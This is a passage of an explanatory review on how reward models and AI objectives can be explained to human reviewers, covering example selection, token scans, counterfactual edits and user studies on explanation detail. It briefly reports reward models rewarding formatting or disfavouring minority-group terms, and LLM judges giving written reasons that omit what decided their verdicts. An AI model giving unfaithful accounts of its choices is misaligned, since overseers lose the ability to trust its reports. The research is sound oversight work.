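Here w and μ are the weights and accumulated features from before, with μ counted from the chosen action onwards. In the grid, let c be the penalty for a white square and g the penalty for the grey one. Under objective B, the detour from the top right shows that g is at least 3c. A route from the bottom right shows only that g is at least c, which the learner can already infer from the first inequality if it knows that c is positive.

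The algorithm lists every inequality that the full behaviour implies and deletes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most inequalities still missing. For objective B, one demonstration from the top right is enough.

On 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features, Brown and Niekum's algorithm chose about 17 single moves on average as examples. A program that learned from those moves took a wrong action in 0.7% of squares. An earlier method, which estimates the remaining uncertainty, stopped after 5 to 8 moves, and 19% to 31% of the resulting actions were wrong.

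People make less reliable learners. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, chose examples of a simulated self-driving car for human viewers. Their algorithm treats the viewer as someone who starts with many candidate lists of weights and updates their probabilities after each example:

P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) × P(example 1 | w) × P(example 2 | w) × …

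The method repeatedly picks the one of 21,216 driving situations that most increases the probability of the car's true weights. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, so the viewer learns little from that situation. The viewer learns much more from a merge next to another car.

The choice of examples also depends on how the viewer reasons. An exact viewer rejects any weights for which the car's path is not the best one. The algorithm needed just one example for this viewer, because every other candidate set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. An approximate viewer rejects weights only if their best path looks clearly different from the one on screen.

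Participants watched the chosen examples and then, in six new situations, picked the car's path from four options. Their score combined accuracy with confidence. Examples chosen for the best version of the approximate viewer led to significantly higher scores than the single example chosen for the exact viewer. That single example was enough for a program to identify the objective among the candidates, so the loss was in what people could infer from it.

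Showing more examples didn't reliably help. Across the conditions, the correlation between the number of examples and performance was only 0.03. The carefully chosen examples also didn't significantly outperform eight examples from random situations (p = 0.23, where the usual threshold is below 0.05).

### Typical cases and exceptions

Huang and colleagues found that the mix of examples was a likely reason. People who saw the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to assume it always merged ahead. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen neither. When the researchers made sure that every strategy appeared at least once, the chosen examples did work better than random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was not corrected for the number of comparisons.

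Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples, which they call prototypes, are rarely sufficient on their own. Kim and colleagues explain in their slides that people tend to over-generalise from them. Their method therefore adds criticisms, which are items that the prototypes represent badly. It first picks prototypes that together resemble the whole collection. For each remaining item x, it then calculates

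f(x) = average similarity of x to the whole collection − average similarity of x to the prototypes

and chooses a varied set of items for which f(x) is far from zero.

In the paper's pilot study, people assigned a new animal photograph to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with a random sample, and 56% with all the images, according to Jitkrittum's (2017) slides of the same title. Adding criticisms to the prototypes also raised the time per question from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes.

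The pilot had only four participants, so it is weak evidence that adding criticisms works better than showing prototypes alone. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later reported a slightly higher result for prototypes alone (53.2) than for prototypes with criticisms (50.6). Showing exceptions could still plausibly help people review reward models. In the earlier flattery example, a single case in which the model penalises agreement with a false claim would correct the reviewer's mistake.

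LIME's procedure for choosing a fixed number of cases can miss such exceptions. It explains many cases, rates each feature's importance by the size of its weights across them all, and repeatedly picks the case whose uncovered features have the greatest total importance. A feature counts as covered once a chosen case gives it any weight, positive or negative. In the earlier length example, once the reviewer has seen a 150-word response that would benefit from more words, the procedure gains nothing by adding a 450-word response that more words would hurt.

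### The most consequential moments

A different approach is to show the moments when a decision matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the system expects after taking action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all available actions. If one turn leads to an expected 900 points and another to 100, the importance is 800. If every turn leads to about 900, it is close to 0. The algorithm watches 50 simulated games and keeps clips of the five most important moments, each 40 steps long. A variant compares each new moment with the most similar clip already chosen, so that the summary isn't five versions of the same scene.

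Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three computer players of Ms. Pac-Man, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. People saw summaries of two players and chose one to play on their behalf. Among 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better player were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the player's first five clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. (If 60% chose correctly with random clips, odds 2.4 times as high would mean about 78%.) In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with the basic version of HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the variant.

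People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose more accurately with clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more certain. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

Researchers still use the method, for example as the baseline for a user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025). But choosing the stronger player is easier than working out what a player is trying to maximise. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two systems of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the important situations. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), such measures of importance favour extreme situations, where some actions are far worse than the best one. That is useful when the stakes are high, but it leaves out ordinary behaviour.

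A more serious problem is that the Q-values come from the same objective the reviewer is trying to check. If a driving reward has no penalty for passing close to cyclists, a near miss hardly changes the expected total, so the algorithm has no basis for selecting it. The summary is then most likely to omit the moments that would expose the fault.

### The best and worst answers

A developer can sometimes avoid choosing examples by having a reward model score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, before the comparison of Gemma and Llama described earlier. They put the same question about the greatest thing ever to ten public reward models and scored every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

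Here too, a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model from one developer had very different top and lowest answers. The Gemma-based model's top answers included "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Its lowest answers were mostly slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model's lowest answers were mostly fragments of computer code, but they also included "homosexuals".

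The reward models also ranked terms for minority groups lower than people did on a website where users vote on more than 7,000 things and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average across the reward models. The voters were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words, but the gap is very large. The researchers suspect that the terms appear disproportionately often in rejected responses in the training data.

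A scan like this covers every one-token answer to the question, so it can expose rewards that nobody thought to test for, but a reviewer will read only the top and bottom of the list. In the Llama-based model, most of the lowest-scoring answers are code, so the reviewer learns little about how the model ranks harmful words against one another. The reviewer also can't infer the ranking for one question from the ranking for its opposite. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, some answers that had scored well for "best", such as "depends", scored well again, and many scored badly both times.

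One-token answers can't show how a reward model scores a good explanation that contains a false claim, or whether it scores long answers higher than short ones. A low score for naming a group as the greatest thing ever also doesn't show how the model would score a history essay about that group. Scoring every possible longer answer soon becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers.

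The researchers therefore used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score, without any guarantee of finding the true extremes. It found similar patterns, which Christian and colleagues treat in their later study as preliminary evidence that the one-token results extend to longer answers. But it also found a higher-scoring answer that could not be seen from single tokens alone. For the Gemma-based model, the best single token scored 4.6 on the original question, while two asterisks followed by "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a preference of about 99% for the longer answer. Chat programs commonly use asterisks for bold type, so part of the gap may be a reward for formatting.

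## What is lost when an objective is explained in free text?

A written explanation states the rule that a reader would otherwise have to work out from examples. An explanation such as "It scored higher because it sets out the steps" takes seconds to read. But a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice, so a developer has to check whether the stated reason affected the score.

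### Changing one attribute at a time

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's choice between two responses by editing them and scoring them again. The method uses a fixed list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in both responses. It then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on that attribute and the rejected one to be better, keeping its changes close to those words. The reward model compares each edited response with the original version of the other.

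In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. Editing the preferred answer to be vaguer lowered its score, but it still beat the other answer. It lost only when it was edited to encourage cheating. This shows that the preference would hold if the answer were less helpful, but not if it were harmful.

Such edits can also distinguish reward models that make the same choice. Two models preferred a response that declined to give out private information about a phone number. One switched its choice when the response became less assertive or less relevant, among other changes. Of the five edits that lowered the other model's score most, only two changed its choice, and they made the response less sensitive and less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy basis for its choice.

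The fixed list of attributes is a limitation, since none of them would have suggested a reward for goblins. There may also be no edit that changes which response is preferred. On a dataset with responses of about 800 words, the method found such an edit to each response in only a third of comparisons.

### Rewrites that change too much

The explanation can be no better than the edit it relies on. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to up to 30% of the words in film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel.

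One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the first two words, so the review no longer began with a vowel, but it also corrected every typo. The score from FsfairX, a public reward model, rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone who trusted the edit would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so the estimated effect of the opening vowel is the difference between their scores, −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

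This correction assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes, on average, in both directions, and that the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. The first assumption may fail for an attribute such as length, because a rewriter has to invent material to lengthen a response and delete material to shorten one. The result is also an average over many responses, so it doesn't explain any single choice.

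For several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short responses suggested a much larger effect of length than rewriting responses twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

Even an edit that preserves the meaning can change a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical questions, and a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time. They argue that researchers should compare every edit test with a baseline of harmless edits. The same advice applies to reward models, whose scores can move slightly after almost any edit.

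### Training an explainer on the results

He and colleagues use edits in a five-step procedure to train RewardExplainer, a small language model that writes explanations without a fixed list of attributes.

1. GPT-4o reads about 4,800 pairs of responses, knowing which one scored higher, and writes possible reasons, called mechanisms. The small model learns to imitate them.
2. The small model proposes its own mechanisms for another 4,000 pairs, with four attempts per pair to get some variety.
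3. For each mechanism, another language model adds the behaviour to the losing response and removes it from the winning one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both edited responses. A mechanism passes if the loser's score rises and the winner's score falls.
5. The researchers train the small model to favour mechanisms that passed both tests over ones that didn't.

After that, the explainer needs no edits to explain a new pair. He and colleagues tested it on 300 unseen pairs, with three mechanisms for each. The table gives the results for FsfairX.

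| Explainer | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both | Predicts the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer before step 5 | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| RewardExplainer | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

On two other reward models, the best versions passed both tests 41.4% and 45.3% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to contrastive explanations. GPT-4o chose three of the 15 attributes for each pair by reading the responses, whereas Jiang and colleagues edit along every attribute to find out which ones matter.

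### Predicting a choice without naming its cause

The 91.6% is less impressive than it looks. It comes from a test in which a judge model reads two responses and one mechanism, then picks the response that fits the mechanism better. But the explainer wrote the mechanism after reading the same two responses and being told which had won. It only had to describe a real difference between them in the right direction, whether or not that difference affected the score.

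Of the 900 mechanisms, about 824 predicted the choice and 436 passed both tests of whether they identified a cause. At least 388, or 43%, therefore predicted the choice but failed at least one of those tests. A developer who trained the reward model to ignore the behaviour described by one of these mechanisms might leave the real cause untouched.

A mechanism that passes both tests can also leave out what a reviewer most needs to know. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The winning response works through several steps to v = 24, and the losing one gives v = 4. All three mechanisms passed, including "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process." A reviewer learns from them that the reward model favours worked steps. None of them covers the fact that both answers are wrong, because the method looks for differences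 between the responses.

Some reward models write their own reasons before giving a verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasons with those of human experts. In one case, the experts preferred a set of advertisements partly because it named the product and kept to the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same set but cited its emojis and clear labels. The best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

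That measures agreement with people, not faithfulness. If o3-mini did choose the advertisements for their emojis, its explanation was accurate and useful to a reviewer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) provides clearer evidence of unfaithful reasons. Language models acting as judges favoured responses labelled as dating from 2025 over ones labelled 1950, but their written reasons didn't mention the labels. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) train judges to write sounder justifications. A sounder justification may be no more accurate about what decided the verdict, though it will probably be more persuasive.

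Prediction is a better test when it concerns new cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted how each would answer similar questions that differed in one or two details. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model.

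However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The language models were explaining their own answers, but the same test would suit a reward model, where a mechanism written to explain the choice in one pair would have to predict the choice in another.

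### When the test is at fault

A faulty rewrite can make a correct mechanism fail or a wrong one pass. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks "Why are waves always on land?" The mechanism was that the better response invites the user to specify the type of wave. The losing response ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The rewriter replaced that with a question about which type of wave the user meant, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7. The new question may have raised the score, or the reward model may have been penalising the irrelevant one about the moon.

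Two language models rated the rewrites of 50 pairs above 9 out of 10 on average, so rewrites as poor as this are probably uncommon. But a judge could easily overlook a small correction, and correcting typos alone moved an FsfairX score by 2 points.

Scores with many small causes are also hard to test. Suppose a behaviour adds 0.1 to the score, while the side effects of each edit add anything from −0.5 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. The correct mechanism would pass each test 60% of the time and both tests 36% of the time, while a mechanism with no effect would pass both 25% of the time. It would then be hard to tell a weak cause from an irrelevant difference using these tests.

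*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests of this kind systematically miss a cause when another one would have produced the same effect. If a reward model gives the same bonus for headings, numbered steps or both, removing the headings from a response that has both does not change the reward. Edits may also be too artificial to affect the model as natural text would. In *Thought Branches* (2025), sentences written by hand and inserted into a language model's reasoning had little influence on its decisions, while replacements the model generated itself had much more.

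These problems can't explain all the failures. Step 5 raised the share of mechanisms passing both tests from 32.3% to 48.4% with the same reward model and rewriter, so better explanations were available for many pairs. Some of that gain may have come from learning which behaviours are easy to add and remove, and these aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. There was no baseline of unrelated edits, so the share of correct mechanisms could be higher or lower than 48.4%.

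### Merging explanations into general sentences

A reviewer can't read a separate explanation for every pair, so the explanations must be combined. He and colleagues did this for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, using mechanisms from 100 pairs. A program grouped mechanisms with similar meanings, and a language model wrote one sentence for each group. A second language model merged those sentences further and discarded any that applied only to particular tasks or subjects, leaving 15 sentences.

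One of the 15 is that the reward model favours responses that answer "plainly and upfront while minimizing unnecessary commentary, embellishment, or digression". A reader could try to apply this to a prompt that asks whether a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit are predators or prey. One response answers in a single plain sentence. The other lists the animals and comments that the elephant is neither, because it is a herbivore that is not usually considered prey.

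The general sentence seems to favour the first response, but RM-Mistral-7B scored it 1.4 and the second 5.1. One of the individual mechanisms for this pair was that the second response provides additional context. Adding such context to the first response raised its score by 0.7, and removing it from the second lowered that response's score by 1.0.

The general sentence isn't exactly wrong, because a reader could decide that the comment about the elephant was necessary, but the reader has to make that judgment. Hardly anyone wants *unnecessary* commentary, so the sentence sounds reassuring whatever the reward model counts as unnecessary.

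The 15 sentences also have no numbers to show how strong each preference is, although two describe something the reward model "sometimes" favours. The numbers in the individual explanation showed that adding bullet points or labels raised the losing answer's score by 1.2 and explaining ambiguous categories raised it by 0.3. Another of the 15 is that the model favours answers that go beyond the question to give background and wider implications. As with a list of principles, the reader can't tell which preference takes priority when plainness and background conflict.

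An explanation loses exceptions by design when the second language model discards patterns tied to particular tasks. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports a pattern that could be lost this way. Three rewriters added lists to responses or removed them, so that the result would not depend on one rewriter's habits. For a leading reward model from Skywork, having a list made an average difference of 0.02 points across a broad mix of prompts, but a difference of 2.30 when users asked for a how-to guide. Saying that the model favours lists would be misleading for most prompts, but saying that it has no preference about them would be badly wrong for guides.

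Language models also tend to broaden claims when they summarise. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that three widely used models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of summaries, depending on the model and the prompt. Most often, they turned a claim about a stated quantity into one about a whole category. Anthropic's Claude models did this much less, and newer models may behave differently. *Generics in science communication* reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret claims about whole categories differently, so two reviewers could read the same 15 sentences and expect different behaviour.

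Merging can also make a mistaken explanation look well supported. He and colleagues describe no add-and-remove tests at this stage, and even the best explainer for RM-Mistral-7B passed both tests less than half the time. If the explainer habitually attributes scores to clear structure, it will do so for many pairs, and the resulting group of explanations will get its own sentence whether or not structure caused the scores.

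## Do longer explanations help reviewers or overload them?

A developer could put back the numbers and exceptions that the 15 general sentences left out, but the longer explanation would be useful only if people could take it in and apply it. Researchers have tested this in many user studies, although only a few of them explained an objective.

### Explaining a reward function

Sanneman and Shah compared several kinds of explanation in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). The most direct kind lists every feature of a reward function with its weight. Abstractions merge several features into one broader concept, and other explanations show the behaviour that the reward leads to. They had proposed four tests of understanding the year before. People choose the best behaviour and demonstrate it, as in the tests described earlier. They also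 explain in their own words how a robot decides, and pick the features it actually uses from a longer list.

Workload rose and understanding fell as the number of features grew. Direct information worked well however complex the reward was, although workload was higher when people received all or nearly all of the information. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information, and with complex rewards they also came with a lower workload and better ratings. The results gave little support to Sanneman and Shah's expectation that demonstrations of behaviour would do better than features and weights once rewards became complex.

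This is a reason to give a reviewer the whole table of weights, if there is one. An ordinary reward model for text has no human-readable table, so an abstraction may be the best option available.

In the other study of this kind, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people a computer player in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the player attacked whichever of four targets it predicted would lead to the highest future score. Reward bars split the predicted score into six parts, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and penalties for damaging a friendly one. Saliency maps highlighted the objects that most affected each bar. One group saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the player's choices.

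Afterwards, people described how the player made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005).

At every decision point, having both explanations slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from the bars alone and the maps alone. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

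At three of the decision points, participants who saw both explanations were the least accurate at predicting the player's next move, and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these, a participant who saw both tried to combine the player's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, while a participant in the control group correctly guessed that the player would attack the weakest enemy. At another decision point, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, apparently because they needed the maps to see how much the player's own health mattered.

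The computer player also had a fault that nobody had planted. During training it sometimes attacked at random, occasionally hitting its own side, and it learned to predict penalties for this. The random attacks stopped after training, but it still predicted the penalties. Eight people pointed this out without being asked to look for faults. All eight had seen the reward bars, which were shown to about half the participants, so roughly one in eight of the people who saw the bars mentioned the fault. The fault barely showed in the player's choices, so people without the bars had almost no chance of finding it.

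### What makes an explanation slow to use

Length is only one reason an explanation may take a long time to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately. They wrote lists of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether it would still be right if one observation changed. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over an answer.

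Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra concept (a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules) added about six seconds, and defining it under its own name instead of writing out the conditions each time added another 8 to 13. Repeating the same condition in more rules made no significant difference.

This complicates the earlier advice to use broad labels. A reviewer already knows what "flattery" means, but a special definition that excludes agreement with false claims is a new concept, and it could take more time to absorb than a few plain lines. Learning it might still be worthwhile in a long document. Each named concept appeared only twice in Lage and colleagues' rules, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it.

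Accuracy showed no clear trend as the rules became more complex. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty appeared in the response times because they had told people to put accuracy ahead of speed. People did make more mistakes when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to choose a recommendation. A reviewer who wants to know what an objective would reward in a new case has to answer questions about changes.

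*COGAM* (Abdul et al., 2020) measured the complexity of charts instead of rules. The charts explained a model that predicts house prices from 12 features. A bar shows a single weight for a feature, while a curve shows how the prediction changes across the feature's range. Turning points divide a curve into sections, and *COGAM* counted each section as one visual chunk. The earlier reward for length, which rises and then falls, would be a curve with two chunks.

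Their program smooths the curves, replaces the nearly straight ones with bars, and removes features that predict little. On some datasets, the result was as accurate as a full set of curves and took about as much effort to read as bars alone. The researchers estimated this effort from the reading times of 305 people. A bar counted as about 0.7 of a curved chunk. However, the chunk counts, together with readers' age and recall, explained only about a third of the variation in reading time (on a logarithmic scale).

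In the main experiment, each person studied one set of charts, drew some of the relationships from memory, and then answered questions while looking at the charts again. A typical question was how much the price would change if a feature rose from one value to another.

| Explanation | Time to study | Recall | What-if answers with charts in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars only | Shorter | Better | Least accurate |
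| Bars and some curves | Shorter | Better | In between |
| Curves only | Longest | Worst | Most accurate |

The fullest explanation was therefore the hardest to remember but the most useful to consult. A reviewer can keep the document open, so the what-if questions are closer to a review than the memory test is. Participants' ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the three versions, so a developer relying on those ratings would have missed the difference in study time.

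These participants were unusually good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey, only 398 passed the initial test. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users probably can't interpret such explanations effectively.

### When people can see the workings and miss the mistake

Someone can understand how a model works and still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

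People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw no weights and were told the model used eight features.

One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Surprisingly, in the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The later experiments changed the task to find out why.

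| Experiment | People | Conditions | Effect of visible weights on correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Harmful |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant effect |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction | Harmful |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | No significant effect |

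Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the strange number of bathrooms. People in the first two experiments might also have stayed too close to their own guess of what the model would predict, but that can't fully explain the harm, which persisted in the fourth experiment, where they made no such guess. The warning removed the harm, which fits the idea of overload. Writing down a price first may have helped similarly, by making people look at the apartment before the model.

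In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear model with eight features had the worst results on typical apartments. They were worse at guessing the model's predictions, strayed further from them, and estimated prices less accurately. The researchers did not plan this comparison, but the result matches the finding that more features make a reward harder to understand.

Extra detail also failed to help a group of experts. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images alone, then ten with each of four versions of an AI system. The first version gave only a diagnosis. The second added probabilities, the third marked the suspected tumour, and the fourth also distinguished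 areas of high and low confidence.

Clinicians were more accurate with any version than without the AI. Showing probabilities made no significant difference to accuracy compared with the plain diagnosis. Accuracy was about 74% with the plain diagnosis, but fell to about 66% with the third version and 67% with the fourth. Clinicians also took about 55% longer per image with the fourth version, and it scored about half a point lower for understandability on a five-point scale.

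Every clinician saw the versions in the same order, from least to most detailed, so fatigue or a harder set of images at the end could have caused some of the decline. The study is weak evidence that the added detail did harm, but it also provides no evidence that the detail improved diagnosis.

The same group's findings on effort are hard to reconcile with simple overload. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan found no significant change in mental demand across the four versions, and stress rose significantly only with the third. They measured each with a single five-point question, so they could have missed moderate changes.

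The type of explanation can matter more than the amount. Herm tested 271 prospective physicians using chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and Rezaeian and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that mental effort depends on the explanation method.

### Trust and the feeling of understanding

Many studies ask people whether they trust or understand a system without testing what they can do with the explanation. In *Explanations that backfire* (Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado, 2022), 573 people judged AI systems that prioritised patients for treatment or predicted reoffending. Participants received either no explanation or one that was opaque, simple or detailed. Opaque explanations reduced trust and understanding. Simple explanations affected both more strongly than detailed ones did, which surprised the researchers.

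The result suggests that a short explanation can be more persuasive than a long one. This could be a problem for reviewers, who may approve an objective because a simple account of it left out the exceptions. The level of detail did not affect how fair people thought the systems were.

Other studies have found the opposite effect on trust. According to Lage and colleagues, Bussone and others found in 2015 that very detailed explanations from a medical support system increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but also reduced trust.

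How much people say they trust a model can also differ from how much they rely on it. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, but they followed both equally closely. This difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment. In a sales-forecasting study that Rezaeian and colleagues describe, SHAP explanations improved decisions and made people rely more on the AI, but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted it.

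*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) makes the best recent case for longer explanations. Anik and Bunt gave 32 people either summaries or detailed accounts of an AI system's training data and asked them to critique the system. With the detailed accounts, participants trusted the system more, felt they understood it better, and thought it was fairer. They preferred the detail even though it increased their workload. Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail instead of minimising it.

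Knowing who labeled the preference data, and how, could help a reviewer find a problem that doesn't show up in the reward model's scores. But a reviewer can feel they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. Learning more about a flawed dataset should sometimes make a reader trust the system less, so higher trust doesn't by itself show that the review was better.

Some behavioural evidence also suggests that complete explanations help. Kulesza and others varied the completeness and accuracy of a recommendation system's explanations. Lage and colleagues report that completeness was important for people to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. Anderson and colleagues interpret their result for the combined bars and maps in a similar way, but they also warn against overwhelming people.

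### Detail on request

A developer can start with a short explanation and let the reader open more detail, which designers call progressive disclosure. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommends this for explaining AI systems because people usually explain things to one another as the need arises, not all at once. For example, a doctor might first see a patient's risk score with a short written explanation, then ask to see similar patients and their outcomes.

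Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until someone requests them, but they did not test this. Anik and Bunt tested progressive disclosure and found that it did not effectively reduce workload, although it improved people's impression that they were learning.

Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives a more favourable account, in which detail combined with progressive disclosure produced the best critiques, with a workload similar to that of the summaries. The workload claim conflicts with the published abstract, which is the better source. The critique result would matter more to a reviewer, since finding problems is closer to the job than feeling informed. However, the page describes four separate groups, which would mean only about eight people in each.

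Splitting an explanation into layers can also make readers miss information. *Better Together?* (2024) describes explanations with several levels of detail for people new to AI. Participants liked being able to explore, but just knowing how much information there was seemed to overwhelm them. Several answered the study's questions by intuition instead of searching for the answer. Some said the information most important to them was in the third level, which the designers had reserved for more detailed and difficult material.

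The same could happen in a review. Suppose a reviewer reads on the first level that a reward model has almost no preference for lists, and its strong preference for lists in how-to guides appears two levels down. The first statement sounds harmless, so the reviewer has no reason to look for an exception. Progressive disclosure works best when readers know what they need, but a reviewer is partly looking for rewards that nobody expected. The developer could put a warning about the exception on the first level, much as the message about bathrooms drew attention to the unusual apartments.

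### Volunteers with minutes and reviewers with days

Most of these participants had little time and little reason to persist. Participants in the apartment studies earned $1 to $2.50, and those in the house-price study earned $2.50 for a survey that took 30 to 40 minutes in its first version. Anderson and colleagues recruited students who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. These students had 8 minutes for most decisions, so they could have run out of time.

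A paid reviewer could accept some of the delays that these studies measured. In the alien experiments, going from one recurring concept to five added about 24 seconds per question. If each of 200 responses took that much longer to review, the review would take 80 more minutes. That is a lot for an online volunteer but a small part of a 40-hour week. A reviewer can also take notes, return to a difficult section the next day, and score new responses to check an interpretation.

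More time doesn't necessarily solve the attention problem, though. People in the apartment studies could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms and still overlooked the combination. A reviewer who spends days reading about an objective could likewise focus on the features the explanation emphasises and miss an odd response. Professional knowledge may help, but the clinicians were experts in reading scans, not in evaluating AI explanations, so their results don't establish how an experienced auditor would perform.

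The tasks also differ, since someone pricing an apartment has to notice that one prediction is wrong, while a reviewer has to judge the rule that produces all the predictions. Seeing the model's weights hampered participants in the first task but helped the researchers with the second. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue them. They note that the flaw would have been much harder to find without the weights.

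The two studies of reward functions are closest to the reviewer's task, and both found that fuller information improved understanding but required more effort. Neither asked people to decide whether an objective was fit to use. The unplanned fault in the strategy game came closest to testing that, and about seven in eight of the people who saw the reward bars did not mention the fault.

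## Do the features that matter most survive simplification?

A shorter explanation of the computer player in the strategy game might have left out its unplanned fault. Many of the methods described earlier keep the features that best predict scores or labels on a typical sample. A rare feature improves those predictions only slightly, even if the objective rewards it strongly.

### A rare feature that training will find

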